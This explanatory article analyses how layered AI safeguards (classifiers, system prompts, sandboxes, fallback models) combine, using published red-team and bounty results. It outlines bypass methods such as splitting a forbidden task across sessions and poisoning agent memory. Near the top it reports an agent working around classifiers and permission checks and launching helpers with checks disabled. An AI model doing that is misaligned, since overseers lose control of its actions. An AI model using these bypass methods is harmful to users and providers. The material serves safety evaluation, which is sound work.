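A guardrail that checks each conversation separately can't detect an attack spread over several. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, reported ten sessions in which its testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of the sessions led to a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Blocking the individual requests would also have blocked legitimate work.

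To find attacks like these, a provider needs records that cover many requests. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, in September the company allowed eligible business customers to use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This exemption lasts until a new system that stores the data under the customer's control is ready. How far back anyone can search for an attack therefore depends on the customer.

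Monitoring can also catch an agent that avoids the other guardrails. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

Other measures make repeated attempts harder. A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given period, and on the Claude API a refused request counts towards the cap. Anthropic also charges for some refused requests to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers signals of an account's trustworthiness when deciding what to block. A provider can also ban an account, though the attacker keeps any answers already received. Someone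 with many accounts can carry on after losing one, and Anthropic says that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

A classifier typically produces a score, and its developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Because attacks are rare, the additional legitimate requests blocked can far outnumber the additional attacks caught.

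Suppose a product receives a million requests and 100 of them are attacks. The table shows three possible thresholds, with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 0.05% | about 500 |
| Medium | 95 | 0.5% | about 5,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 2% | about 20,000 |

Even the loose threshold blocks more than five legitimate requests for every attack. Moving to the strict one catches nine more attacks and blocks about 19,500 more legitimate requests. In general, if r is the share of requests that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are now the classifier's true and false positive rates, legitimate requests outnumber attacks among those blocked whenever

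FPR × (1 − r) > TPR × r

With the loose threshold, the classifier would have to block fewer than one in 11,000 legitimate requests to avoid this.

A strict threshold may still be justified, since one missed attack could do far more harm than thousands of needless refusals. Attackers can also try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65% with the loose threshold, compared with about 10% with the strict one.

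Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A jailbreak may unlock only requests in this margin, which Anthropic would have been willing to allow if it could have identified them reliably. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. An attack success rate that counts every bypass of a classifier would include them, even if none gave an attacker useful help.

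The harm done by a false positive depends on what happens after it. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of auto mode's classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. A slower second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, which reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the second stage can't catch dangerous actions that the first missed, and it releases some that the first caught. In a set of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Even at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. The agent can try another route, so a false block usually leads to a retry rather than ending the session.

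Developers can also improve the classifier itself, which may reduce false positives without letting more attacks through. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and a later version by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05%. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less often in the later version. Anthropic reports that the extra computation required fell from 23.7% to about 1%.

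Fable's largest published reduction in fallbacks is in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change reached Fable 5 in August, before Fable 5.1 came out, so both models now have it. It mainly helps people with medical questions or schoolwork, while professional research requests still go to Opus.

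The cyber safeguards changed with Fable 5.1. In its announcement, Anthropic expects Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Allowing work that the system used to block reduces interventions even if the classifier gets no better at recognising attacks.

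The policy change probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 and resisted an automated attacker about as well. Its safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The billing rules also suggest that false positives remain more common in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, which as of September 2026 included biology but not cybersecurity.

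## Calculating a system's risk from the failure rates of its layers

An attack that gets past a classifier hasn't succeeded yet, because the model may still refuse it. Nor does an attack succeed if the model would have complied but the classifier blocks it. In the simplest deployed system, a model with one filter that can only block, the attacker needs the model to comply and the filter to miss. The probability of both is

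P(system fails) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complies)

A test of the bare model measures only the first factor. The second factor is how often the filter misses attacks that the model would comply with, which can differ from the filter's overall miss rate. Different models comply with different attacks, so the second factor can change even if the filter doesn't.

### A worked example with 1,000 attacks

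Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 attacks to a bare model and to an input filter. The model complies with 200 of them and the filter misses 50. If the two fail independently, the filter misses 5% of the 200 attacks that the model complies with, or 10, so the system fails on 1% of the attacks.

The two totals don't show whether that is right. The model might refuse all 50 of the attacks that the filter misses, in which case the system never fails. Or it might comply with all 50, and the system fails 5% of the time. In general, if the model complies with a share a of the attacks and the filter misses a share b, the system's failure rate lies between

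max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for where it falls between those limits:

failure rate = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Multiplying the separate rates is correct only when ρ is zero. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Attacks that beat both model and filter | Correlation | System's failure rate |
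|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 1% |
| 27 | about 0.2 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.46 | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.2 nearly triples the system's failure rate. The correlation can't go above 0.46 here, because the model complies with many more attacks than the filter misses.

The overlap can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a buyer plans to put the same filter in front of either model A or model B, and the filter misses the same 50 attacks in both cases.

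| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the bare model complies with | 200 | 100 |
| Of those, attacks the filter misses | 5 | 40 |
| Bare model's failure rate | 20% | 10% |
| System's failure rate if failures were independent | 1% | 0.5% |
| System's actual failure rate | 0.5% | 4% |

Model B looks twice as secure in the bare test, but the system built on it fails eight times as often. Knowing the filter's overall miss rate wouldn't have helped the buyer, since multiplying each model's failure rate by 5% also favours B. The buyer needs to know how many of the attacks that beat each model also get past the filter. With a fixed list of attacks, the tester can easily find this out by running A's 200 successful attacks and B's 100 through the filter and counting the misses.

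Alotaibi and Ahmed found a case in which a filter's block rate was a poor guide to its value. They sent 800 attack prompts to Llama 2 with different guardrails around it. A probe on the model's activations blocked 514 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those anyway. A simple check for unusual text blocked only 295, but these included prompts that would otherwise have worked.

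With more than two layers, the calculation needs one conditional probability for each additional layer. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) illustrates this with a caregiver robot that is safe only if all three of its layers work. Individually, the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives 78.7%. But the second layer works 94% of the time when the first has worked, and the third works 96% of the time when the first two have. The probability that all three work is therefore 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%, so the simple product is too pessimistic.

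### Why the same attacks may beat several layers

Some designers choose layers that work in very different ways, to make it more plausible that the layers fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, takes its seven layers from five fields, including network security and aviation safety. It argues that layers which examine different features of a request tend to miss different attacks. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between layers, it calculates a combined attack success rate of 0.8%, compared with more than 90% for a single layer.

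Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether guardrails' errors are independent, using 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. The guardrails were 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

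These were pairs of guardrails rather than a model and its guardrail, but the arithmetic is the same. Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and the judges, though there was too little data to establish independence. Because the rules and the judges work very differently, this result gives some support to the idea behind *CivicShield*. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

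A guardrail whose errors are independent can still perform poorly. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions involving cloud services, which they weren't written to cover. Yang added a pack of cloud rules, which reduced the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth. But the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, so it added no protection to a system with three judges.

A model and a classifier may make some of the same errors because both learned from the public internet and have the same gaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on their wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture,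 and also if both are accurate. Neither study tested jailbreaks, but if the pattern carries over, a stronger classifier could miss fewer attacks than a weak one while sharing a larger fraction of its misses with the model.

Gaps in language coverage are a more specific example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if an input classifier can't parse Telugu written in another script, the output classifier probably can't either. Miss rates measured in English would then be a poor guide to miss rates in an Indian deployment.

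A disguise could also fool both layers at once. If an attacker makes a harmful request look like routine work, the model may comply for the same reason that the filter lets it through. Yang looked for this effect and found the opposite. Commands hidden by encoding or indirect wording got past both judges in a pair less often than plain commands did. But the test was weak, because at most three of the hidden commands got past any pair of judges, and nobody had designed them to fool the judges.

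Some overlap would occur even if the layers had nothing in common, because some harmful requests are easier to get a model to answer than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly ran the same automated attack against Vicuna without guardrails, the results of separate runs had a correlation of 0.62, since the attack tended to succeed on the same requests. No pair of the seven guardrails they tested had a correlation clearly above that. Accounting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation between guardrails on Vicuna (excluding the strongest guardrail, which blocked nearly everything), but only 34% on Llama 2. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured.

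The reason layers fail on the same requests doesn't change how often the system fails, but it does affect what a developer should do. Replacing one layer may help if two layers share a blind spot, but if some requests are hard for every layer, they will probably be hard for the replacement too.

### When the bare rate is an upper limit

A conditional probability can't exceed 1, so the formula implies that the bare model's attack success rate is an upper limit on the system's. This requires the same attacks, the same number of attempts and guardrails that can only block, because then any attack that beats the deployed system must also have beaten the bare model. The filter's miss rate on the same attacks is an upper limit too, so the system in the first example can't fail more than 5% of the time, even though the model fails 20% of the time. Models answer with some randomness, so the system's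 measured rate can still come out higher than the bare model's by chance.

The condition about attempts is the easiest to violate. If a test of the bare model allows one attempt per request, the success rate it measures is not an upper limit for an attacker who gets 100 attempts.

The limit can also fail when the attacks change. When Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for prompts that would beat bare Llama 2, they succeeded on about 15% of the harmful requests. They then continued the search with a guardrail in place, starting from the prompts they already had, and the new prompts beat the bare model on 42% of the requests. The original 15% therefore underestimated the bare model's failure rate and couldn't serve as an upper limit for systems built on that model.

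**Rerouting** breaks the limit because a second model answers some of the requests. The formula then needs a term for each model:

P(system fails) = P(main model answers and complies) + P(fallback model answers and complies)

The fallback model may comply with an attack that the main model would have refused. This may have happened in the Shade coding test of Fable 5.1 described earlier. Anthropic reports that the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time against Opus 4.8, but none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. If Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to Opus 4.8 equally well, the classifiers made the system much less secure against prompt injection by sending those requests to an older model.

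The 369 requests were the ones that didn't set off a classifier, though, so they may have been easier to resist than a random sample would have been. Shade's training on earlier Claude models could also make its attacks work better on Opus 4.8. Fallback isn't always a disadvantage either. In Gray Swan's benchmark of known injections, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time against the fallback model and 0.07% of the time against Fable 5.1.

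**Altering the input** means the upper limit no longer applies, because the model doesn't receive the attack that the tester tried on the bare model. One guardrail that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested changes some characters in several copies of a request, has the model answer each copy, and returns a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever was more common. This works if the changes disrupt the attack, but most of the answers may comply if the changes make the model less likely to refuse. That could be why Llama 2 failed on 53 of 100 prompts with this guardrail and 42 without it, although chance could also explain the difference. A system prompt also changes the input, so a system that uses one doesn't strictly meet the conditions for an upper limit either.

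**Manipulated guardrails** are dangerous when they can do more than block. If an attacker persuades a block-only filter to approve everything, the system is no worse than the bare model. But if a guardrail can also approve actions that the agent would otherwise have referred to a person, an attacker who manipulates it can get approvals that the bare agent had no power to give. Another risk arises when one model reads untrusted content and passes its findings to a second model that controls the tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an attack sent through that channel can reduce the whole arrangement to a single layer.

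Informative refusals can change which attacks the system faces, because the attacker can learn from them what to reword. Anthropic includes this kind of feedback in one of its own tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. An automated attacker can make up to 400 calls, learns when it has been blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. If the guardrail can only block, any attack that succeeds would also beat the bare model. But the feedback may lead the attacker to a weakness that the bare test missed, so the measured failure rate of the guarded system can be higher than that of the bare model.

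### Why published figures for separate layers don't multiply

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives separate figures for the model and its classifiers. Working as a Claude Code agent without added safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and failed to refuse the other 9.7%. In a separate test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example of harmful cyber activity. Multiplying 9.7% by the classifiers' miss rate of zero would imply that the system never fails, which Anthropic doesn't claim. It says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

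The main problem is that the two tests used different prompts. The refusal test had 61 prompts, including requests for malware, code to flood a website with traffic, and software to monitor someone without their consent. The classifier test used examples from the categories that Anthropic's cyber safeguards are meant to block. To calculate the system's failure rate, Anthropic would have to run the classifiers on the coding requests that Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse.

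The average refusal rate also doesn't show which requests Mythos 5.1 complied with. Anthropic ran each prompt 10 times, so 9.7% is about 59 of 610 runs. The model might have complied almost every time with six of the prompts, or once each with 59 of them. In the first case, the security of the guarded system on this test would depend almost entirely on whether the classifiers recognise those six requests, and a perfect classifier score on other examples wouldn't show that they do.

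Even a classifier that catches all of n randomly chosen examples could have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 examples, that would be 1%. The refusal figure isn't quite a bare-model result, because the test included the Claude Code system prompt. Catching an attack also doesn't necessarily end it, because flagged requests usually go to Opus 4.8.

In the card, Anthropic writes that a prompt injection attack on auto mode's two checks "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both, but this doesn't make the two failures statistically independent. Anthropic doesn't show the action classifier the content the agent has read, which gives some reason to expect the checks to fail on the same attacks less often. Measuring how much less often requires a test that records both results for each attack.

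Even the definition of a miss may vary between layers. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of deciding. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer would have stopped all 47, but 9.8% if the product has no reviewer to stop them. Applying the lower figure from a published test to an unattended agent would understate the judge's miss rate by a factor of seven.

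Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions from separate tests with attacks on the complete system. They put six guardrails around Vicuna, leaving out the strongest one so that enough attacks would succeed to measure. With just one of the six in place, 65% to 75% of attacks succeeded. Multiplying the six rates would predict a success rate of about 14% against all six together. But each rate already includes the model's own tendency to comply, so the product counts that tendency six times.

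A more careful prediction counts only the harmful requests that got past every guardrail when each was tested separately, which gives 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six guardrails together, they succeeded on 57%. This was still better than the 65% for the best single guardrail, but less than half the predicted improvement. Both models in the study are small and old, so the size of the error may not carry over to current products. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) also found that layered pipelines can be weaker than the separate scores of their layers suggest.

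Separate tests also underestimated how many harmless requests the complete system would refuse. They predicted that Vicuna with all seven guardrails would refuse 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that Vicuna had not refused with any single guardrail.

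## The same model tested with and without guardrails

A tester can avoid these problems by sending the same attacks to the same model twice, once with the guardrail and once without. Only a few such comparisons are public, and most come from companies that sell the model or the guardrail.

### Adding a system prompt

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, introduced earlier, compares four Claude models with and without the claude.ai system prompt while the production classifiers are off. The table restates the results as shares of harmless responses, with Anthropic's margins of error and how much the prompt lowered each model's failure rate.

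| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 11-fold |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 2.5-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 4-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 7-fold |

A rank correlation measures how well the first column predicts the order in the second. It runs from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

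rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Fable 5 ranks first in both columns, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 each drop one place, and Fable 5.1 rises two. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 0.4.

Four models are too few for that correlation to mean much. Two random orderings of four models have a correlation of 0.4 or higher in 9 of 24 cases. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are also just 0.01 percentage points apart on claude.ai, well within the margin of error, and swapping them would change the correlation to −0.2. The evidence for Fable 5.1's rise is much stronger. It is 1.7 points behind Opus 5 without a system prompt and one point ahead with one. Both gaps are larger than the two models' combined margins of error.

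Anthropic graded strictly. Many of the drug-related answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use, so the failure rates without guardrails probably overstate how often the models gave real help.

Anthropic repeated the comparison with longer conversations, in which another Claude model played a user trying to steer the tested model towards harm. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, first without a system prompt and then on claude.ai.

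| Model | Self-harm | Child safety | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% → 94% | 84% → 100% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 91% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% → 90% | 88% → 96% | 91% → 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 88% → 93% |

In the self-harm and child safety tests, the order of the models almost reverses when the system prompt is added, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 in each. The margins of error are wide, up to 14 points in the self-harm test, so much of the change in order may be chance. But a buyer who used the bare results to choose a model would have gained nothing. In the elections test, the system prompt made no clear difference to any of the four models.

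The system prompt may help most where Anthropic has written instructions for a known weakness. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the bare model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope, even while discouraging it. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions against this to the claude.ai system prompt, which partly solved the problem. When a developer fixes the failures that a bare-model test reveals, the test result becomes a worse predictor of how the deployed system will behave. Developers who use the API without a system prompt don't get this fix, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar safeguards.

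The system prompt also made every model refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for Fable 5.1, at 0.34 percentage points, and largest for Sonnet 5, whose refusal rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. Fable 5.1 also had the largest drop in failures, which suggests that the increase in refusals isn't a good guide to how much protection the prompt adds.

### How a score for GPT-5 became an attack success rate

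The best-known comparison of this kind outside Anthropic comes from 2025 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 by the security firms SPLX and NeuralTrust. VentureBeat reported that the tests found a "raw" attack success rate of 89%, which fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release* gives failure rates of 89% for the unprotected model, 43% with a basic system prompt and 45% with a hardened system prompt.

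SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), which the company published the day after GPT-5's release, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It tested each model in three configurations: with no system prompt, with a short set of general safety instructions, and with a prompt written by SPLX's own hardening product. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
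|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, overall | 11 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-5, security | 2.26 | 43.27 | 55.40 |
| GPT-5, safety | 13.57 | 57.15 | 51.57 |
| GPT-5, business alignment | 1.74 | 43.06 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, overall | 29 | 81 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, security | 81.95 | 52.37 | 94.40 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 20.06 | 94.54 | 97.62 |
| GPT-4o, business alignment | 0.00 | 72.03 | 98.82 |

The 89% is 100 minus the overall score of 11. It isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense, because the overall score covers much more than attacks. For example, the business alignment category includes refusing tasks outside the product's purpose and not promoting competitors. A model with no system prompt has no stated purpose or competitors, so it had little chance of passing. Both models scored below 2 in that category without a prompt, but those scores are little evidence of how secure the models are.

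SPLX also doesn't say how it weighted the categories in its overall scores. Both prompted configurations of GPT-5 scored 100 in a fourth category, hallucination and trustworthiness. A simple average of the four categories would put the hardened prompt ahead of the basic one, at about 69 to 61, but the hardened prompt is slightly behind in SPLX's overall scores. SPLX doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario or the method of judging either.

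The fall to below 1% doesn't appear in SPLX's post, and SPLX couldn't have measured a two-week change on the day after release. VentureBeat may have taken it from another source. VentureBeat's comparison table also labels the 89% as "pre-patch", but SPLX compared different system prompts, not versions of GPT-5 from before and after a patch. The table sets the 89% beside a 4.7% success rate for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages come from different attacks and different definitions of failure, so they can't show which model is more secure.

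The scores without a system prompt correctly predicted which of the two models would do better with one, since GPT-4o led GPT-5 overall in all three configurations. They were a poor guide to the size of the improvement. The hardened prompt took GPT-4o almost to the top of the scale and left GPT-5 near the middle. GPT-4o's security score fell by almost 30 points when SPLX added the basic prompt. One possible reason is that a system prompt gives attackers something new to extract or override, but SPLX doesn't discuss the drop.

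SPLX sells prompt hardening and runtime guardrails and recommends both in the same post, so a low score for the unprotected model helps its sales. The poor overall result for SPLX's own prompt on GPT-5 helps less, although SPLX used it to argue that customers also need runtime guardrails.

### Adding classifiers

Anthropic ran the first large test of dedicated classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the older pair of input and output classifiers described earlier. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block.

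They tested the classifiers with jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Of the attacks held out from training, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers in place. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations.

The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues kept only the attacks that had gotten a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds using the same dataset the test attacks came from, which may have made the result with guardrails slightly better than it would be on new attacks.

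A second comparison used prompts from attacks on a guarded prototype. Sharma and colleagues had invited 405 people to break it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They later replayed a random tenth of the prompts against four configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Bare model | about 14% |
| Bare model with input classifier | 2% |
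| Bare model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of these prompts. Sharma and colleagues think that participants, trying to get past the classifiers, had often changed their questions so much that the answers no longer helped. The bare model therefore looks fairly secure on this list and very insecure on the other, even though both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers made a large difference on both lists, and on this one they provided almost all the protection, since refusal training lowered the success rate by only about two points.

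The prototype that achieved the 0.5% refused about 44% of ordinary claude.ai traffic, which is too much for any product. An improved version did better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

About 183 people actively took part in the bounty programme, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty on the first classifiers produced one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round.

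One report seemed at first to describe a universal jailbreak, but the system had kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier flagged an answer. The model and the classifier had both behaved as expected, and the leak came from the software connecting them. Testing the two separately would not have revealed the leak, however many attacks the testers tried.

Cunningham and colleagues' successor system went through several designs, and red-teamers attacked each one in turn. A serious weakness here means one that let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

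| System | Model behind it | Serious weaknesses found | Queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

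The reduction in cost is large, but the gain in security is less certain. If the production version were no more secure than the earlier design, red-teamers would have found between three and four weaknesses in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. No participant found a universal jailbreak in the production version, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Participants didn't find one in the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

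The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, its rate was only 0.073%, so most of the difference must come from something other than the new architecture, such as the choice of threshold.

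All four rows describe systems with guardrails, and the model behind the guardrails is not the same in all four. Cunningham and colleagues defend this by arguing, citing the earlier work, that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. If they are right, a bare-model test would reveal very little about the security of a system like this. However, the evidence comes from one company's models and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where Anthropic had built classifiers for exactly the attacks under test. A general-purpose filter may not determine a system's robustness to the same degree.

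Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions in the disguised formats that two successful attacks required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who beats the guarded system may therefore get less useful help than one who beats the bare model. An attack success rate could still count the two results equally.

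### Taking away the model's refusals

In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (2026), Roy Belio of the software company Red Hat wanted to test the infrastructure around an agent without any help from the model. When a model refuses an attack, the tester can't find out whether anything else would have stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every one of Belio's attack prompts, so he used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that someone had altered to remove its refusals. It served the same purpose as a helpful-only model and complied every time.

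The model ran inside OpenClaw, an agent that can execute commands and remember things between sessions. Belio sent 91 attack prompts to each of three configurations. The first had no protections. The second ran the agent's commands in a sandbox, a separate container that held no passwords or keys and had restricted network access. The third added a classifier that checked the input for prompt injection.

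| Type of attack | No protections | Sandbox | Sandbox and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking control of the wider cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions by encoding | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting instructions in the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

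The sandbox stopped credential theft because it contained no credentials to steal. That protection should hold for any model, however easily an attacker can manipulate it. A bare-model test can't predict this kind of protection, which doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

The classifier's contribution is harder to assess. According to Red Hat's summary, it stopped the encoded attacks, but most of the fall, from 56% to 11%, came when Belio added the sandbox. The classifier detects attempts to override an agent's instructions. It let through plainly worded requests to send private data to an outside server because it couldn't detect that the user shouldn't be making them.

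Nothing reliably stopped attacks on the agent's memory. Writing to memory is part of the agent's normal work, so the sandbox allowed it, and the classifier couldn't distinguish a malicious note from a legitimate one. The success rate rose from 17% to 33% after Belio added the classifier, but the classifier probably didn't help the attacker. The 91 prompts covered 15 groups of attacks, or about six per group, so the rise could be a single extra success.

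If Belio had used Claude Opus 4.6, all three configurations would have scored 0% and looked equally secure. The difference between them would have mattered only once an attacker found a jailbreak for the model. But his percentages overstate the risk of running the same agent with a model that usually refuses. They estimate how often the infrastructure fails if the model complies, which a bare-model test doesn't measure.

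Belio recommends testing the model first, then testing the infrastructure with a compliant model whose refusals have been removed, and treating the gap between the two results as the real attack surface. But that gap isn't the system's failure rate, which depends on which attacks get past both the model and the infrastructure. The altered model may also attack less skilfully than a stronger one would, because the method used to remove its refusals can damage its reasoning.

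Red Hat sells the platform Belio used for the test, and its documentation lists the classifier as supported. The article promotes both, but it also reports in detail where they failed, which makes it more credible than a vendor test in which the product stops every attack.

### What the model can do with safeguards on and off

Guardrails also change how capable the system is, which matters for judging how much harm a successful attack could do. The cyber scores in Anthropic's card come from Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off, although the card describes that model inconsistently. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, vetted life scientists get relaxed safeguards only for their own field, so the cyber scores don't describe the product those scientists use.

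In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. It produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. In another test, it had to find and exploit new flaws in open-source software. It reached the highest grade on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic published no matching scores for Fable 5.1. It concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8 does, because of the fallback to Opus 4.8. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who openly asks for an exploit, but it doesn't cover an attacker who disguises the request well enough to keep Fable 5.1 answering. Outside testers had to examine that possibility separately.

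Terminal-Bench 4.0 is one of the few tests with scores for both configurations. The model works from a command line on 66 demanding engineering and science tasks. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on, so the fallback models completed the flagged cybersecurity and biology tasks. Anthropic says this probably lowered the score.

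The gap of 5.1 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Failing three or four of the 66 tasks outright would produce a gap of this size, so the safeguards could have had a large effect on a few tasks and none on the rest. The gap between Fable 5 (42%) and Mythos 5 (45%) was similar but smaller.

These are legitimate tasks, so the lost points measure inconvenience to customers rather than a reduction in danger. An average over 66 mostly unrelated tasks can't show how much dangerous ability the guardrails remove. Anthropic would need to publish the cyber scores with safeguards on to show that.

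How much the safeguards lower a benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its graphical interface, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench, the fallback model could still earn the points after an intervention.

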